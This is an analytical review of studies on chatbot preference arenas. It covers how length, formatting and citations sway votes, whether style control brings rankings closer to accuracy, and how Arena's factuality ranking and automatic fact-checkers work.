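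These voters were paying attention. They passed 100 of 102 checks in which one answer was off-topic, and the researchers threw out votes cast too quickly for the voter to have read both answers. But visitors to an AI conference are not typical users, and some of the models gave unusual answers. The lowest-rated model, which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had trained, gave answers with a median length of 473 characters, and a fifth of them were shorter than 150. Rejecting a one-line reply to a request for advice does not show a bias toward longer answers.

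The 72% therefore reflects both a preference for long answers and the fact that the better models wrote more. After the regression controlled for model strength and formatting, the length coefficient was only 0.17 (95% interval −0.04 to 0.37), so it could be zero. List items (0.29) and bold text (0.22) had larger coefficients. In a second round later that month, the length coefficient rose to 0.39 and the one for bold text dropped to about zero. The two regressions used only 795 and 1,096 votes, so it is not surprising that the coefficients changed. The evidence that style as a whole is associated with winning is much stronger than the evidence about any one feature.

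Before the second round, each agent received the votes on its own model and had three more days to improve it. The DeepSeek-trained model's median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, and the model went from 207 points behind NVIDIA's own chatbot version of the base model to 35 points behind, even with style control. It may have gained because its answers were now complete, or because style control removes only part of the effect of length. But another model gained 98 points on the same measure with answers of about the same length as before. The GPT-6 Astra-trained model's median answer shrank from 519 tokens to 305, and the model stayed level with NVIDIA's.

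The researchers also compared the voters' ranking, without style control, with rankings from 20 benchmarks. It was closest to the ranking from WildBench, a set of chat tasks scored by a model judge (rank correlation 0.95). Correlations were also high for GPQA, a test of science knowledge (0.77), and SciCode, a test of scientific coding (0.82), but not for two sets of competition maths problems (0.10 and −0.30). With ten models, any correlation between −0.65 and 0.65 could be chance. The model with the best score on one of the maths sets came eighth of ten with voters. Its reasoning was so long that it sometimes reached the length limit and the site had to force it to answer, which gave voters a fair reason to mark it down.

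Larger datasets also suggest that votes reward ability as well as style. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025), a preliminary economics paper on Arena votes, finds that a model's perceived quality correlates strongly with its benchmark performance and reasoning ability. Consumers' tastes differ mainly over style, such as readability, verbosity and tone, so people who prefer different answer lengths may still agree about which model is more capable.

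The association with length also appears outside Arena. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard where verified users, each limited to one account, compare two answers during ordinary chats. The answer on the left won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other and 20% when it was 2,000 tokens shorter.

Answers that took longer to load also won more often. Scale AI suggests that users may take a delay as a sign of deeper thought, but warns that unmeasured factors could explain the pattern. One possibility is that the model did think for longer. The report's comparison of Claude models with and without extended thinking gives this some support, because the thinking versions did better on difficult prompts. Thinking made little difference on easier prompts, which were the majority. Scale AI's style control adjusts for loading time, which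 lowers slow models' scores whether or not the extra time improved their answers.

### Citations that do not support the claim

Citations should help voters check an answer, so researchers can use them to see whether voters do. Miroyan and colleagues ran Search Arena, a section of the Arena site for models that search the web, for seven weeks in spring 2025. They collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes on 13 models. Only about a fifth of the prompts asked for a simple fact. The rest asked for things such as recommendations and analysis.

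The same kind of regression as style control gave a length coefficient of 0.334 overall and 0.156 for prompts that asked for a fact. Voters' apparent preference for length therefore depends on the question, as one would expect if they partly wanted the extra content. The number of citations had a coefficient of 0.209. With that number held constant, citing technology sites (0.073), community platforms such as Substack (0.061) and social media (0.057) was associated with winning, while citing Wikipedia was associated with losing (−0.071).

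Voters may have had good reasons to reject answers that cited Wikipedia. When the researchers looked at the rejected answers, they found that the Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question, or out of date when the voter wanted news. In one example, a voter with a question about sports news preferred an answer that cited a news outlet's sports pages.

More worryingly, voters also favored answers with more irrelevant citations. For about 800 conversations, a language model split the answers into claims and checked whether each cited page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it. The number of supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and the number of irrelevant ones 0.27, while contradicting citations had no significant effect. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that voters do not distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations, and may respond to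 the mere presence of a citation.

That suspicion is reasonable, but the coefficients do not establish it. An answer with more cited claims of any kind probably covers more of the topic, which voters may like. An irrelevant citation also doesn't make the claim false, since the label includes loosely related sources and inferences that go slightly beyond the cited page. The near-equal coefficients are, however, hard to reconcile with the idea that voters routinely open the links and penalize irrelevant citations.

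The researchers also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search on the ordinary text arena and hid the citations. Over 544 comparisons the two versions did about equally well, but voters preferred the version with search on questions that asked for a fact (p = 0.012). So voters were responding to something in the text itself, probably the more precise names, dates and figures. The votes do not show whether these details were correct.

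To check whether people were voting at random, the researchers had three experts judge 100 samples. Leaving out ties, the experts agreed with the users 68% of the time, against 50% for guessing. With at most 100 comparisons, the margin of error is about nine points, which still rules out pure guessing. The experts' choices were also preferences, and the experts did not know what the users had in mind, so the figure does not measure the voters' accuracy. It does suggest how much to expect of a model judge on this kind of data, since one that matched seven votes in ten would be doing about as well as the experts.

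### The same models, judged more harshly

Votes used to check AI judges also reflect voters' standards at the time. The November 2026 study of rising standards by Chen and colleagues found a steady increase in "both are bad" votes on unchanged models. The study also includes a simple check, without regression, of fourteen pairs of models that were matched against each other at least 50 times in 2023 and again in 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose for every pair, and the average went from 15.5% to 23.3%.

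New visitors with higher expectations explain part of the rise, since people who arrived later were harsher from their first vote. But individual voters also became harsher, by 1.90 percentage points a month. The study identifies voters by a code derived from their network address, so what it counts as one voter may be several people. The most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes, but excluding those votes barely changed the trend. Harder prompts don't seem to explain the rise either, because it also appeared on easy English prompts.

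The models on the site improved so much that an average one from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against an average one from May 2023. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes across all comparisons was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end. The study can't establish whether voters wanted more from an answer or had become better at spotting flaws. If they had become better at spotting flaws, missed errors would be less of a concern, but testing this would require answers with known errors.

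Rankings are less exposed because they rest on comparisons, but they are not immune. The Bradley-Terry fit counts "both are bad" as a tie, so more of these votes pull ratings together. Suppose the stronger model keeps winning two thirds of the decisive votes, but decisive votes fall from 70% to 56% of the total, about as large a drop as occurred during 2024. The implied gap between the models shrinks from 83 points to 66, although neither model has changed and voters who choose a winner are as discerning as before.

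Chen and colleagues show that a platform can remove most of the drift by keeping some unchanged models in circulation. For each of 18 such models, they estimated the monthly drift from comparisons that did not include that model, then subtracted it. This reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

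## Does adjusting for length and formatting bring rankings closer to accuracy?

Nobody has shown that adjusting for length and formatting brings rankings closer to accuracy. The largest study so far compared a voting site's rankings with scores on outside benchmarks and found that they matched slightly less well after adjustment for formatting, though the differences could easily be due to chance. Those benchmarks also measure a model's general ability, not whether the answers people voted on were correct.

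### Bias or quality?

Style control removes a bias if presentation sways voters regardless of content, but if longer and better organised answers tend to be better, it removes some of the quality that the ranking is supposed to measure.

Experiments support the bias explanation. Wu and Aji found that crowd raters tended to prefer long answers with major errors to short correct ones. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), adding an explanation to a model's answer made participants rely on the answer more, whether it was right or wrong. When the answer was wrong, participants who saw an explanation got the question right only 17.2% of the time, less often than those who saw none.

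Longer answers can also be less accurate. In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (2024), 14 models answered questions from five datasets, and concise answers scored higher than verbose ones on every dataset, for example 65.1 against 51.5 on MMLU. But most of these questions can be answered in a few words, so the result may not hold for requests for advice or explanation.

Voters often pick a winner even when the answers have little content to compare. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed about 136,000 Arena votes from 2025 and found over 1,000 prompts that were only greetings. The answers to these often barely differed, yet voters picked a winner 79% of the time, compared with 72.5% across all prompts. The researchers think these choices were arbitrary, which would add noise without favouring any style, but a friendlier tone could have decided some of them.

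Crowd votes seem to depend on style more than expert labels do. *WorldPM* (2025) tested how well reward models predicted several sets of preference labels, with and without a separate term for length and formatting. The term made little difference for expert labels but a substantial difference for Arena votes and GPT-4 labels.

According to the quality explanation, voters who want information will tend to pick longer answers even if they don't care about length, because it takes words to convey information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) splits an answer's quality into desirability, which covers things like consistency and does not depend on length, and information mass, which usually grows with length. The paper tested this account on model judges, not people, but Huang and colleagues interpret their own human votes similarly, as a preference for complete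 and detailed answers.

Formatting can help too. If two answers give the same facts about contesting a parking fine, but one numbers the steps and puts the deadline in bold, its readers are less likely to miss the deadline, so it is the better answer. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 103 studies on teaching materials, with 12,201 participants, in which headings, emphasis and similar cues improved how well learners remembered material and applied it. Those learners weren't choosing between competing answers, but chatbot users also need to understand and remember what they read, so clear communication should count in a ranking meant to measure usefulness.

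Choosing what to adjust for involves judging which features of an answer are only presentation. *MedArena* (2026), which ranks models by clinicians' votes, adjusts for whether an answer contains citations as well as for its length and formatting. But a citation lets a doctor check a claim, so it is odd to treat it as only presentation.

### What wins a vote on the French government's arena

Zilinskas and his co-authors tried to separate these explanations with votes from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government launched in 2024. It works much like Arena. According to *compar:IA* (2026), the government wanted preference data from French speakers because existing arenas collect mostly English data. Their study covers 137,293 decisive votes, at most one per conversation, and ranks 116 models. For each vote, the researchers reconstructed only the text the voter could see at the time, excluding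 later replies and hidden reasoning.

They added formatting, length and language features to the Bradley-Terry model. The language features include readability, sentence length and vocabulary variety. To measure variety, they slid a 50-word window along the answer and averaged the share of distinct words in each window. A window with 40 distinct words scores 0.8. This measure hardly depends on the answer's length, unlike a count over the whole answer.

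The table shows how much an answer's odds of winning change when it exceeds the other answer by one standard deviation on a feature. All the figures are adjusted for which models wrote the answers.

| Feature | On its own | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
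| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | | | +16.8% |

These percentages are changes in odds, so the effects are smaller than they sound. Between two equally strong models, 19.0% higher odds raises the chance of winning from 50% to 54%, and 11.0% higher odds raises it to 53%. The figures aren't comparable with Arena's coefficients, because this study uses the absolute difference between two answers and Arena uses the relative difference.

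The coefficient for bold text falls by more than half from left to right. The last column covers only 127,092 votes because some comparisons lacked the language measurements. The smaller sample doesn't explain the drop, since bold text had a coefficient of 20.4% on those same votes when the regression included only formatting.

### Why the features cannot be separated

Longer answers tend to contain more bold text, headers and lists. Suppose that in nearly every comparison the longer answer also has more bold text, and that it wins 60% of the time. A regression that attributes those wins to length would predict the votes about as well as one that attributes them to bold text. Only the few comparisons where the shorter answer has more bold text can separate the two effects, and those may be unusual in other ways. The estimate for each feature therefore depends heavily on which others are in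 the regression. For example, lists look important on their own but almost irrelevant in the last column, although the votes are nearly the same.

The 8.3% for length is particularly hard to interpret. The full regression also includes the number of different words as a share of all words in the answer, which falls automatically as an answer gets longer and repeats common words. That share had a coefficient of −26.3%, so it probably absorbs part of the association with length. The association also differs greatly between short and long answers, which a single figure can't show. One standard deviation of extra length went with 44.6% higher odds among shorter answers, but only 6.3% among longer ones. This is consistent with voters wanting a complete answer and caring less about length once they have one.

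Vocabulary variety has the largest positive coefficient and is the hardest to dismiss as style. A voter can see bold text at a glance but has to read an answer to notice its vocabulary. Specific answers use more varied words because they contain names and technical terms. When Zilinskas and colleagues excluded capitalised words, a rough way to remove names, the coefficient fell only to 13.3%. The remaining effect could still reflect technical detail, in which case adjusting for vocabulary variety would penalise models for being specific.

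The regression also has no variable for whether an answer was correct. If correct answers tend to be longer or more varied in vocabulary, the regression will attribute some of the effect of correctness to those features, and collecting more votes will not fix this. Accounting for which model wrote each answer helps only partly. It reduced the coefficient for bold text from 29.1% to 11.0%, so much of the raw pattern comes from popular models using more bold text. But it doesn't account for differences between answers from the same model, which can give a full, well-organised answer to one question and a poor one to the next.

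The link between formatting and votes also depends on the task. Code blocks were associated with winning on coding requests (+13.1%) and losing on writing requests (−6.1%). Bold text had a positive coefficient for most tasks, but not for translation (−11.8%, with an interval that includes zero), where there is usually no reason to emphasise anything. These results are consistent with voters rewarding formatting when it is useful, but they are only suggestive because the researchers sorted prompts with untested keyword rules and about a third were labelled "other".

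The strongest hint in the other direction comes from longer conversations. After adjustment for length and language, bold text raised a response's odds of winning by 15.8% when voters had seen one exchange, but by 3.1% when they had seen at least two. The effect of vocabulary variety fell much less, from 16.2% to 13.7%. Perhaps voters rely less on visible formatting once they have learned more about each model from its answers to follow-up questions.

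But users decide whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups may differ in their questions or goals. The researchers also counted bold text over the whole visible conversation, and ten extra bold phrases are less noticeable spread over four answers than in one. This probably isn't the full explanation, because it should affect length in the same way, and the length coefficient fell only from 10.9% to 7.7%.

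### Comparing the rankings with outside benchmarks

Adjusting for length and formatting changes the ranking a great deal. With all the features included, 36 of the 116 models moved at least ten places. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 rose 43 places, while its gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48. On the site's live leaderboard in July 2026, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

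The adjusted order mostly fits what many people already thought, which would make it more believable to them but doesn't show that it is more accurate. Some placements don't fit, such as Google's small Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite staying in 4th place while the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 15th to 27th.

For a more objective test, Zilinskas and colleagues compared three versions of the ranking with benchmarks that don't use arena votes. The broadest is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale. The figures are rank correlations, where 1 means both lists rank the models in the same order.

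| Benchmark | Models | Raw | Formatting adjusted | Fully adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| SciCode (scientific coding) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
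| Aider Polyglot (coding) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks, but every 95% interval for the change includes zero. The seven results are also far from independent, because they use the same rankings and overlapping sets of models, and the Epoch index probably includes some of the other benchmarks. Seven falls out of seven are therefore more likely to occur by chance than seven tails in seven coin tosses, which happens less than 1% of the time.

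The result for the Epoch index is the most informative because it covers the most models. The interval for the change in correlation runs from −0.079 to +0.054, so a large improvement is unlikely, at least for those 38 models. They don't include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium, so the test doesn't show whether the largest moves were right. Full adjustment lowered the correlation further, by 0.081, although that interval also includes zero, barely. A larger fall would make sense if vocabulary variety partly measures substance.

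The much smaller arena run by Huang and colleagues gave a similar result. Across its ten models, progress on benchmarks had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the raw human ratings and 0.72 with the style-controlled ones.

If adjusting for formatting lowers a ranking's correlation with capability, that doesn't show that formatting is a sign of quality. If newer models are more capable and also use more bold text, voters who looked only at bold text would still produce a ranking that correlates with capability. Removing their bias would then lower the correlation. Compar:IA's more popular models do format more, with a correlation of 0.60 between a model's average formatting and its raw rating.

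The benchmarks also don't test whether the answers people compared were factually correct. A high score on FrontierMath is not evidence that a model gave the right deadline for a French tax return. To find out whether adjustment brings the ranking closer to accuracy, someone would have to check the facts in those answers, then see whether the adjusted or unadjusted ranking better predicts the results. Arena's factuality ranking is a step toward such a test.

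Zilinskas and colleagues also compared their rankings with four versions of Arena's leaderboard. Adjusting for formatting slightly raised all four correlations, again with intervals that include zero. But a closer match to another preference ranking is not evidence of accuracy. The researchers recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side, which seems sensible because the gap between them shows how much a model's position depends on the adjustment.

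*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) points out that an AI judge can learn to rely on a feature that doesn't cause people's preferences. Even if people choose long answers purely for their content, a judge that learns from their votes may reward length.

### Changing the presentation and keeping the content

An arena could test whether presentation itself changes votes by showing the same answer with bold text and headers to some voters and without them to others, then comparing how often each version wins. Zilinskas and colleagues propose this experiment and predict that if formatting works as a cue, it will matter more in single exchanges than in longer conversations.

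Researchers have run simpler versions on both model judges and people. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, made 200 pairs of answers for each of several features, removing the feature from one answer in each pair. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with a list 76% of the time. They didn't show these pairs to people, so their evidence about human voters comes from ordinary Arena votes.

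Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested human raters in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They took 100 short questions from Arena and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each one to make it longer, more structured or heavier in jargon. For length and structure, they told GPT-4o to change nothing else. GPT-4o then rewrote the result in the opposite direction, so that both answers in a pair were rewrites. Three paid raters compared each pair, and the majority decided which answer was preferred.

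People chose the longer version 33.7% of the time and the version with more jargon 20.9% of the time. Reward models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, and people preferred it about as strongly. The figure for length matches 30 of the 89 pairs with a clear majority. With that many pairs, the margin of error is about ten points, so the preference for shorter answers is unlikely to be chance.

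This is the best available evidence that voters don't like length for its own sake. If padding puts people off, longer answers probably tend to win on arenas largely because of what they contain. Adjusting for length would then discount some real quality.

The experiment has its own problems, however. The published example of a lengthened answer adds details, such as a recommended 30 minutes of exercise a day, but also many pompous phrases like "cardiovascular system functionality". Raters may have disliked the wording more than the length. They also had to justify each choice in writing and were instructed to pay close attention to content and formatting, so arena visitors who skim two answers may be easier to impress with length.

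The result for structure is probably exaggerated too. In a sample of ordinary preference data, people chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured. Rewritten pairs differ in little besides structure, so raters have more reason to notice it. Still, in the experiment, people often preferred the structured version when the content was roughly the same, so formatting itself can win votes.

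Clearer wording has a less consistent effect. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), people compared scientific texts with AI paraphrases. On average, they found the paraphrases clearer and more exciting, but they disagreed about which version was more trustworthy and preferred the human original for a substantial share of the texts.

None of these experiments settles whether a preference for structure is a bias. Numbered steps may be easier to use than the same facts in a block of text, so preferring them can be reasonable. To separate usefulness from bias, researchers would also need to vary correctness. They could write a right and a wrong answer to each question, make a plain and a formatted version of each, and have people compare every right version with every wrong one. If people pick the wrong answer more often when only that answer is formatted than when neither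 is, formatting misleads them. If they pick the right answer more often when both are formatted than when neither is, formatting helps them judge.

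## Do voters pick the more accurate answer?

Nobody has published a reliable figure for how often voters pick the less accurate of two answers. Arena ran the largest audit so far, checking over 2 million claims in answers that visitors had compared. It found only a weak link between how much people like a model and how accurate it is, but it reports this link for whole models, not for individual votes. Smaller studies show that people sometimes choose the answer with more mistakes, but not how often this happens on a public site.

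### How Arena checks the facts

Arena launched its factuality ranking on 14 July 2026 as an optional view of its text and search leaderboards. Arena took a random sample of past comparisons and extracted the atomic claims, or single checkable statements, from both answers in each. For example, "The current president of the US is 82 years old" is checkable, but an opinion about the president's performance or a detail in a made-up story is not.

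A system of AI search agents then looked for evidence on the web and gave each claim a probability of being true. Arena calibrated these probabilities against claims it had already verified. If the calibration works, about 80% of the claims given an 80% probability are true. The answer with the higher average probability wins the factuality comparison, and a larger gap counts as a stronger win.

| | Text | Search |
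|---|---|---|
| Comparisons checked | about 130,000 | about 40,000 |
| Claims checked | over 1.3 million | over 700,000 |
| Comparisons with at least one checkable claim | 76% | 88% |
| Average claims per answer | 5 | nearly 10 |
| True claims | 87% | 89% |

Search answers have a slightly higher share of true claims than text answers, but they make nearly twice as many claims. The average search answer therefore contains about one false claim, compared with about 0.65 in the average text answer. Arena automatically sends prompts that seem to need the web to the search section, so the questions differ, and the higher number of false claims doesn't show that searching causes errors.

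### From checked claims to a combined rating

For two answers with average truth probabilities p_A and p_B, Arena converts the gap into a result between 0 and 1:

y = 1 / (1 + e^(−(p_A − p_B)/T))

A result near 1 is a clear win for A, 0.5 is a tie, and a result near 0 is a clear loss. The constant T controls how much a given gap in accuracy affects the result. Arena set T so that the factuality results vary as much as the human votes do. Most human voters pick a winner rather than a tie, so this setting probably makes even modest gaps in accuracy count as nearly full wins.

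If only one of the two answers makes checkable claims, the factuality result is a tie when those claims are true on the whole and a loss for that answer when they are false on the whole. If neither answer makes any, only the human vote counts. A model therefore can't lose on factuality by avoiding claims, and it gets no credit for correct information against a model that avoids them. Arena relies on the votes to penalise unhelpful answers.

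The final rating comes from a single Bradley-Terry fit to both kinds of result. Leaving out a small penalty on extreme ratings, the fit minimises:

L = (1 − w) × L_votes + w × L_facts

Each loss L measures how badly the ratings predict the recorded results, and w is the factuality weight, 25% by default. Suppose model A wins 60% of votes against model B, but its average factuality result is 0.35. If these were the only two models, and each loss were an average over its own comparisons, the combined fit would put A's chance of winning at 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.35, or about 54%. A's rating lead would shrink from 70 points to 26.

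For B to overtake A, A's average factuality result would have to drop below 0.20. If A won only 52% of the votes, it would have to drop below 0.44. Arena says the default weight makes it essentially impossible for an inaccurate model to top the leaderboard. That is plausible when the leading models are close in votes, but a model with a large lead in votes could stay on top despite poor accuracy.

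### A higher average can come with more errors

Scoring answers by the average probability that their claims are true can reward the answer with more mistakes. Suppose one answer makes ten claims, each with a 90% chance of being true, and another makes two claims at 85% each. The first wins because its average is higher, even though it has one expected error and the second has 0.3. Counting errors instead would favor the second answer, despite its having only 1.7 expected true claims compared with nine in the first.

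Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) compares an answer with lots of information, 90% of it true, to one that says very little but is entirely true. The short answer has the higher average factuality score, although Arena thinks people would prefer it only when the stakes are extremely high. Arena calls its own checking "very pedantic", which is one reason the default weight is not higher.

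Real models also rank differently depending on how one counts. Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *NewsBench*, put 3,135 questions about politics and current events to four models and had an AI system check the claims in the answers:

| Model | Claims per answer | False claims | Answers with a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.9 | 0.85% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 | 3.07% | 24.6% |
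| Grok 4.3 | 19.0 | 3.62% | 42.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.0 | 4.30% | 41.1% |

Claude has the highest rate of false claims, but slightly more of Grok's answers contain at least one false claim, because Grok makes more claims. At a rate of about 4% of claims, about four in ten answers contain a false one.

Longer answers also tend to have a lower share of accurate claims. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote biographies of different lengths, and the share of supported claims fell from about 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. This seems to happen mainly because the model uses its most reliable knowledge first and then has to add less reliable details. A model that writes longer answers may therefore win votes even though its claims are slightly less accurate.

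An average also treats every claim as equally important. A recipe with nine correct details and a dangerously wrong oven temperature scores 90%. The score depends on how the software divides sentences into claims. An answer with one true sentence and one false one scores 50% if each sentence counts as one claim, but 80% if the software splits the true sentence into four. In *ElementCheck*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) describe how splitting can also produce needlessly small claims, change their meaning or remove context that a checker needs. Their method checks simple sentences whole and examines the parts only when a sentence is complicated.

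### Popular models are only slightly more accurate

Arena found a weak positive correlation between voter preference and factuality across models. As factuality counts for more in the score, most of the models that lead on votes lose points. OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models mostly hold steady or rise, while Claude and Gemini models hold steady or fall. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.1 fall sharply.

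Much of that pattern would appear with any two weakly related measures. Models at the top of one will usually rank lower on the other because they have little room to rise. A drop shows only that a model ranks lower on accuracy than on popularity, not that it is inaccurate.

Models can apparently become more popular without becoming more accurate. Preference scores have risen for nearly every company's models, but Arena found steady improvement in factuality only at OpenAI. The factuality of Google's and Anthropic's models has stayed roughly the same for the past year.

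None of this shows how often voters picked the less accurate answer. If voters generally prefer models with a friendly tone but usually reject answers with obvious blunders, the overall ranking could still follow friendliness and have almost no correlation with accuracy. Popularity could also follow accuracy merely because newer models are both more accurate and better written.

Arena already has the data to answer this question, since each audited comparison has both a human vote and a factuality result. It would need to take the comparisons where one answer was clearly more accurate and report how often voters chose the less accurate one. Its published results don't include that figure.

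### Votes and facts in the same comparison

Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, compared individual votes with the content of the answers, although they measured coverage rather than truth. They used about 5,100 comparisons from Search Arena. For each one, GPT-4.1 read relevant web pages and both answers, then listed the facts that a good answer should contain, about 12 on average. It scored each answer by how many of those facts the answer covered.

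Voters chose the answer with better coverage in 1,862 of 3,475 decisive votes, or 54%. The remaining 46% includes comparisons where coverage was about equal, as well as votes for the answer with worse coverage. On English prompts, voters chose the answer with the lower coverage score 17% of the time.

That 17% is not an error rate either. GPT-4.1 compiled its list partly from the answers, so an invented fact could get onto it and earn credit. Some votes against the coverage score were also reasonable. One visitor typed only "Potatoes" and preferred an answer about cooking methods and varieties, while the score favoured one about history and nutrition.

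*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked whether answers were true in only 50 conversations. Twelve responses made factual claims, and 9 of those contained at least one error. In two cases, too few to estimate a rate, the user had picked the option with the most mistakes. The errors were mostly plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers or invented book titles by real authors, and users did not always notice them. But one user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up.

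People may also choose a false answer because the true one is uninformative. In *Fool Me, Fool Me* (2024), 80 participants each made five choices between a false answer and a true but uninformative one. They chose the false answer 68% of the time. When the researchers then asked them to check a statement from the answer they had chosen, 85% of those who had chosen the false answer correctly judged whether the statement was true. So being unable to check facts may not fully explain the preference, though participants might not have checked until they were told to.

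Surge AI, which sells human annotation and so has a commercial interest in showing that unpaid voters are unreliable, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, the voter preferred an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The losing answer correctly said that the sizes differ. The areas are about 64 and 117 square inches, so at equal depth the rectangular pan holds over 80% more.

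That voter was wrong, but Surge's 52% disagreement rate doesn't measure how often voters are wrong. Surge doesn't explain how it selected the votes, who reviewed them, whether the reviewers checked facts or how it treated ties. If it counted only votes for a winner, 52% is about how often two people choosing at random would disagree. That is hard to reconcile with Search Arena, where experts agreed with users on 68% of comparisons. If Surge included ties, the figure is less surprising, because there are more ways to disagree. Surge also says voters skim for two seconds, but gives no timing data.

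Surge AI has since launched a rival leaderboard, Antidote, where experts grade answers to prompts from their own past work, check the citations and run the code. The announcement includes more Arena votes. In one, a visitor asked how to turn $1,200 into $12 billion in five years and preferred a confident five-year plan to an answer explaining that this would take a ten-million-fold return. These examples show that bad votes happen, but Surge chose them to make its case, so they are weak evidence of how common bad votes are.

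### How accurate are the automatic checkers?

Arena's audit is reliable only if its fact-checking is accurate. Many automatic checkers work like the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), introduced in 2024. A language model first splits an answer into individual claims. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own, for instance by replacing "the film" with the film's title, and drops claims that are irrelevant to the question. For each remaining claim, it writes a Google query and reads the results, repeating this five times by default, and then decides whether the results support the claim.

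Zhao and colleagues tested SAFE on 786 claims from AI-written biographies. Three people with full internet access checked each claim, and SAFE agreed with their majority verdict on 84.5% of claims. An older method, FActScore, agreed on only 70%, largely because it checks claims against a single Wikipedia page. For example, an actor's biography may correctly name a film's director, but FActScore marks the claim as unsupported if the actor's page doesn't mention the director. The researchers' own method, which tries Wikipedia first and then makes one Google search, reached 89.3%. It was also about four times faster than SAFE, which took 28 minutes and cost about $0.49 per answer.

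Biographies are fairly easy to check. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested checkers on 621 claims from AI-written research reports, where the evidence may be spread over several papers. SAFE was right on 55.9% of them. Checkers like SAFE read only short extracts from search results, and often reject a true claim when those extracts don't contain the evidence. The researchers' own agent reads whole documents and asks follow-up questions about them. It was right on 83.4% of the claims with GPT-4.1, the same model SAFE used, and on 87.2% with GPT-5. The GPT-4.1 version cost $1.16 per claim, so checking 2 million claims would cost over $2 million.

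Human checkers struggled with these claims too. The researchers recruited specialists with PhD-level expertise to check reports in their own fields, and hid claims with known answers among the rest. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the 143 hidden claims correctly. Since 120 of those claims contained planted errors, the specialists must have missed at least 33 errors. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after three rounds of reviewing verdicts and evidence from increasingly strong AI agents. So when an automatic checker disagrees with a human expert about a difficult claim, the expert may be wrong.

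On news and politics, Wilde and colleagues found that even experienced fact-checkers often disagreed, with agreement of 0.39 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected scale similar to kappa. They disputed, for example, a claim that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem, where the verdict depends largely on how strictly one reads "most". The AI checker matched the experts' final verdicts on about 74% of claims. Because the researchers designed the test so that about a fifth of the claims were false, a checker that labeled every claim true would have matched at least as often while catching no errors.

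The AI checker's main fault was rejecting claims the experts accepted. A senior fact-checker reviewed over 200 such cases and found that the AI was right, or had a defensible objection, in 60% of them. For example, one answer claimed that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired when some remained. The error rates for the four models above therefore probably include many loosely worded claims as well as plainly false ones.

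A checker's random mistakes mostly cancel out in a ranking based on over a million claims, but consistent mistakes can bias it. For example, if Arena's agents tend to reject true but obscure claims, models that give specialised answers will look less accurate than they are. Calibrating the probabilities overall won't necessarily correct this.

The checker's random mistakes matter more for judging individual votes. If voters always chose the more accurate answer but the checker identified it only 85% of the time, voters would seem to choose the less accurate answer in 15% of comparisons. Any future estimate from Arena's data would have to allow for these mistakes, perhaps by having people recheck a sample of the comparisons where the vote and the checker disagree.

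### Do experts choose differently from lay raters?

Domain experts should notice errors that other people miss, and Wu and Aji's better-educated raters favoured correct answers more strongly than the crowd did. There is less evidence from specialised fields, and much of it measures agreement rather than accuracy.

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), lay users, subject experts and a model judge compared answers about dietetics and mental health. Lay users agreed with the judge 80% of the time in both fields, significantly more often than the experts did. Telling the judge to act as an expert lowered its agreement with lay users to 76% and raised its agreement with the experts. So the two groups wanted different things from an answer, but the agreement figures can't show whether this was because lay users missed errors or because they had other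 priorities, such as how much clinical detail to include.

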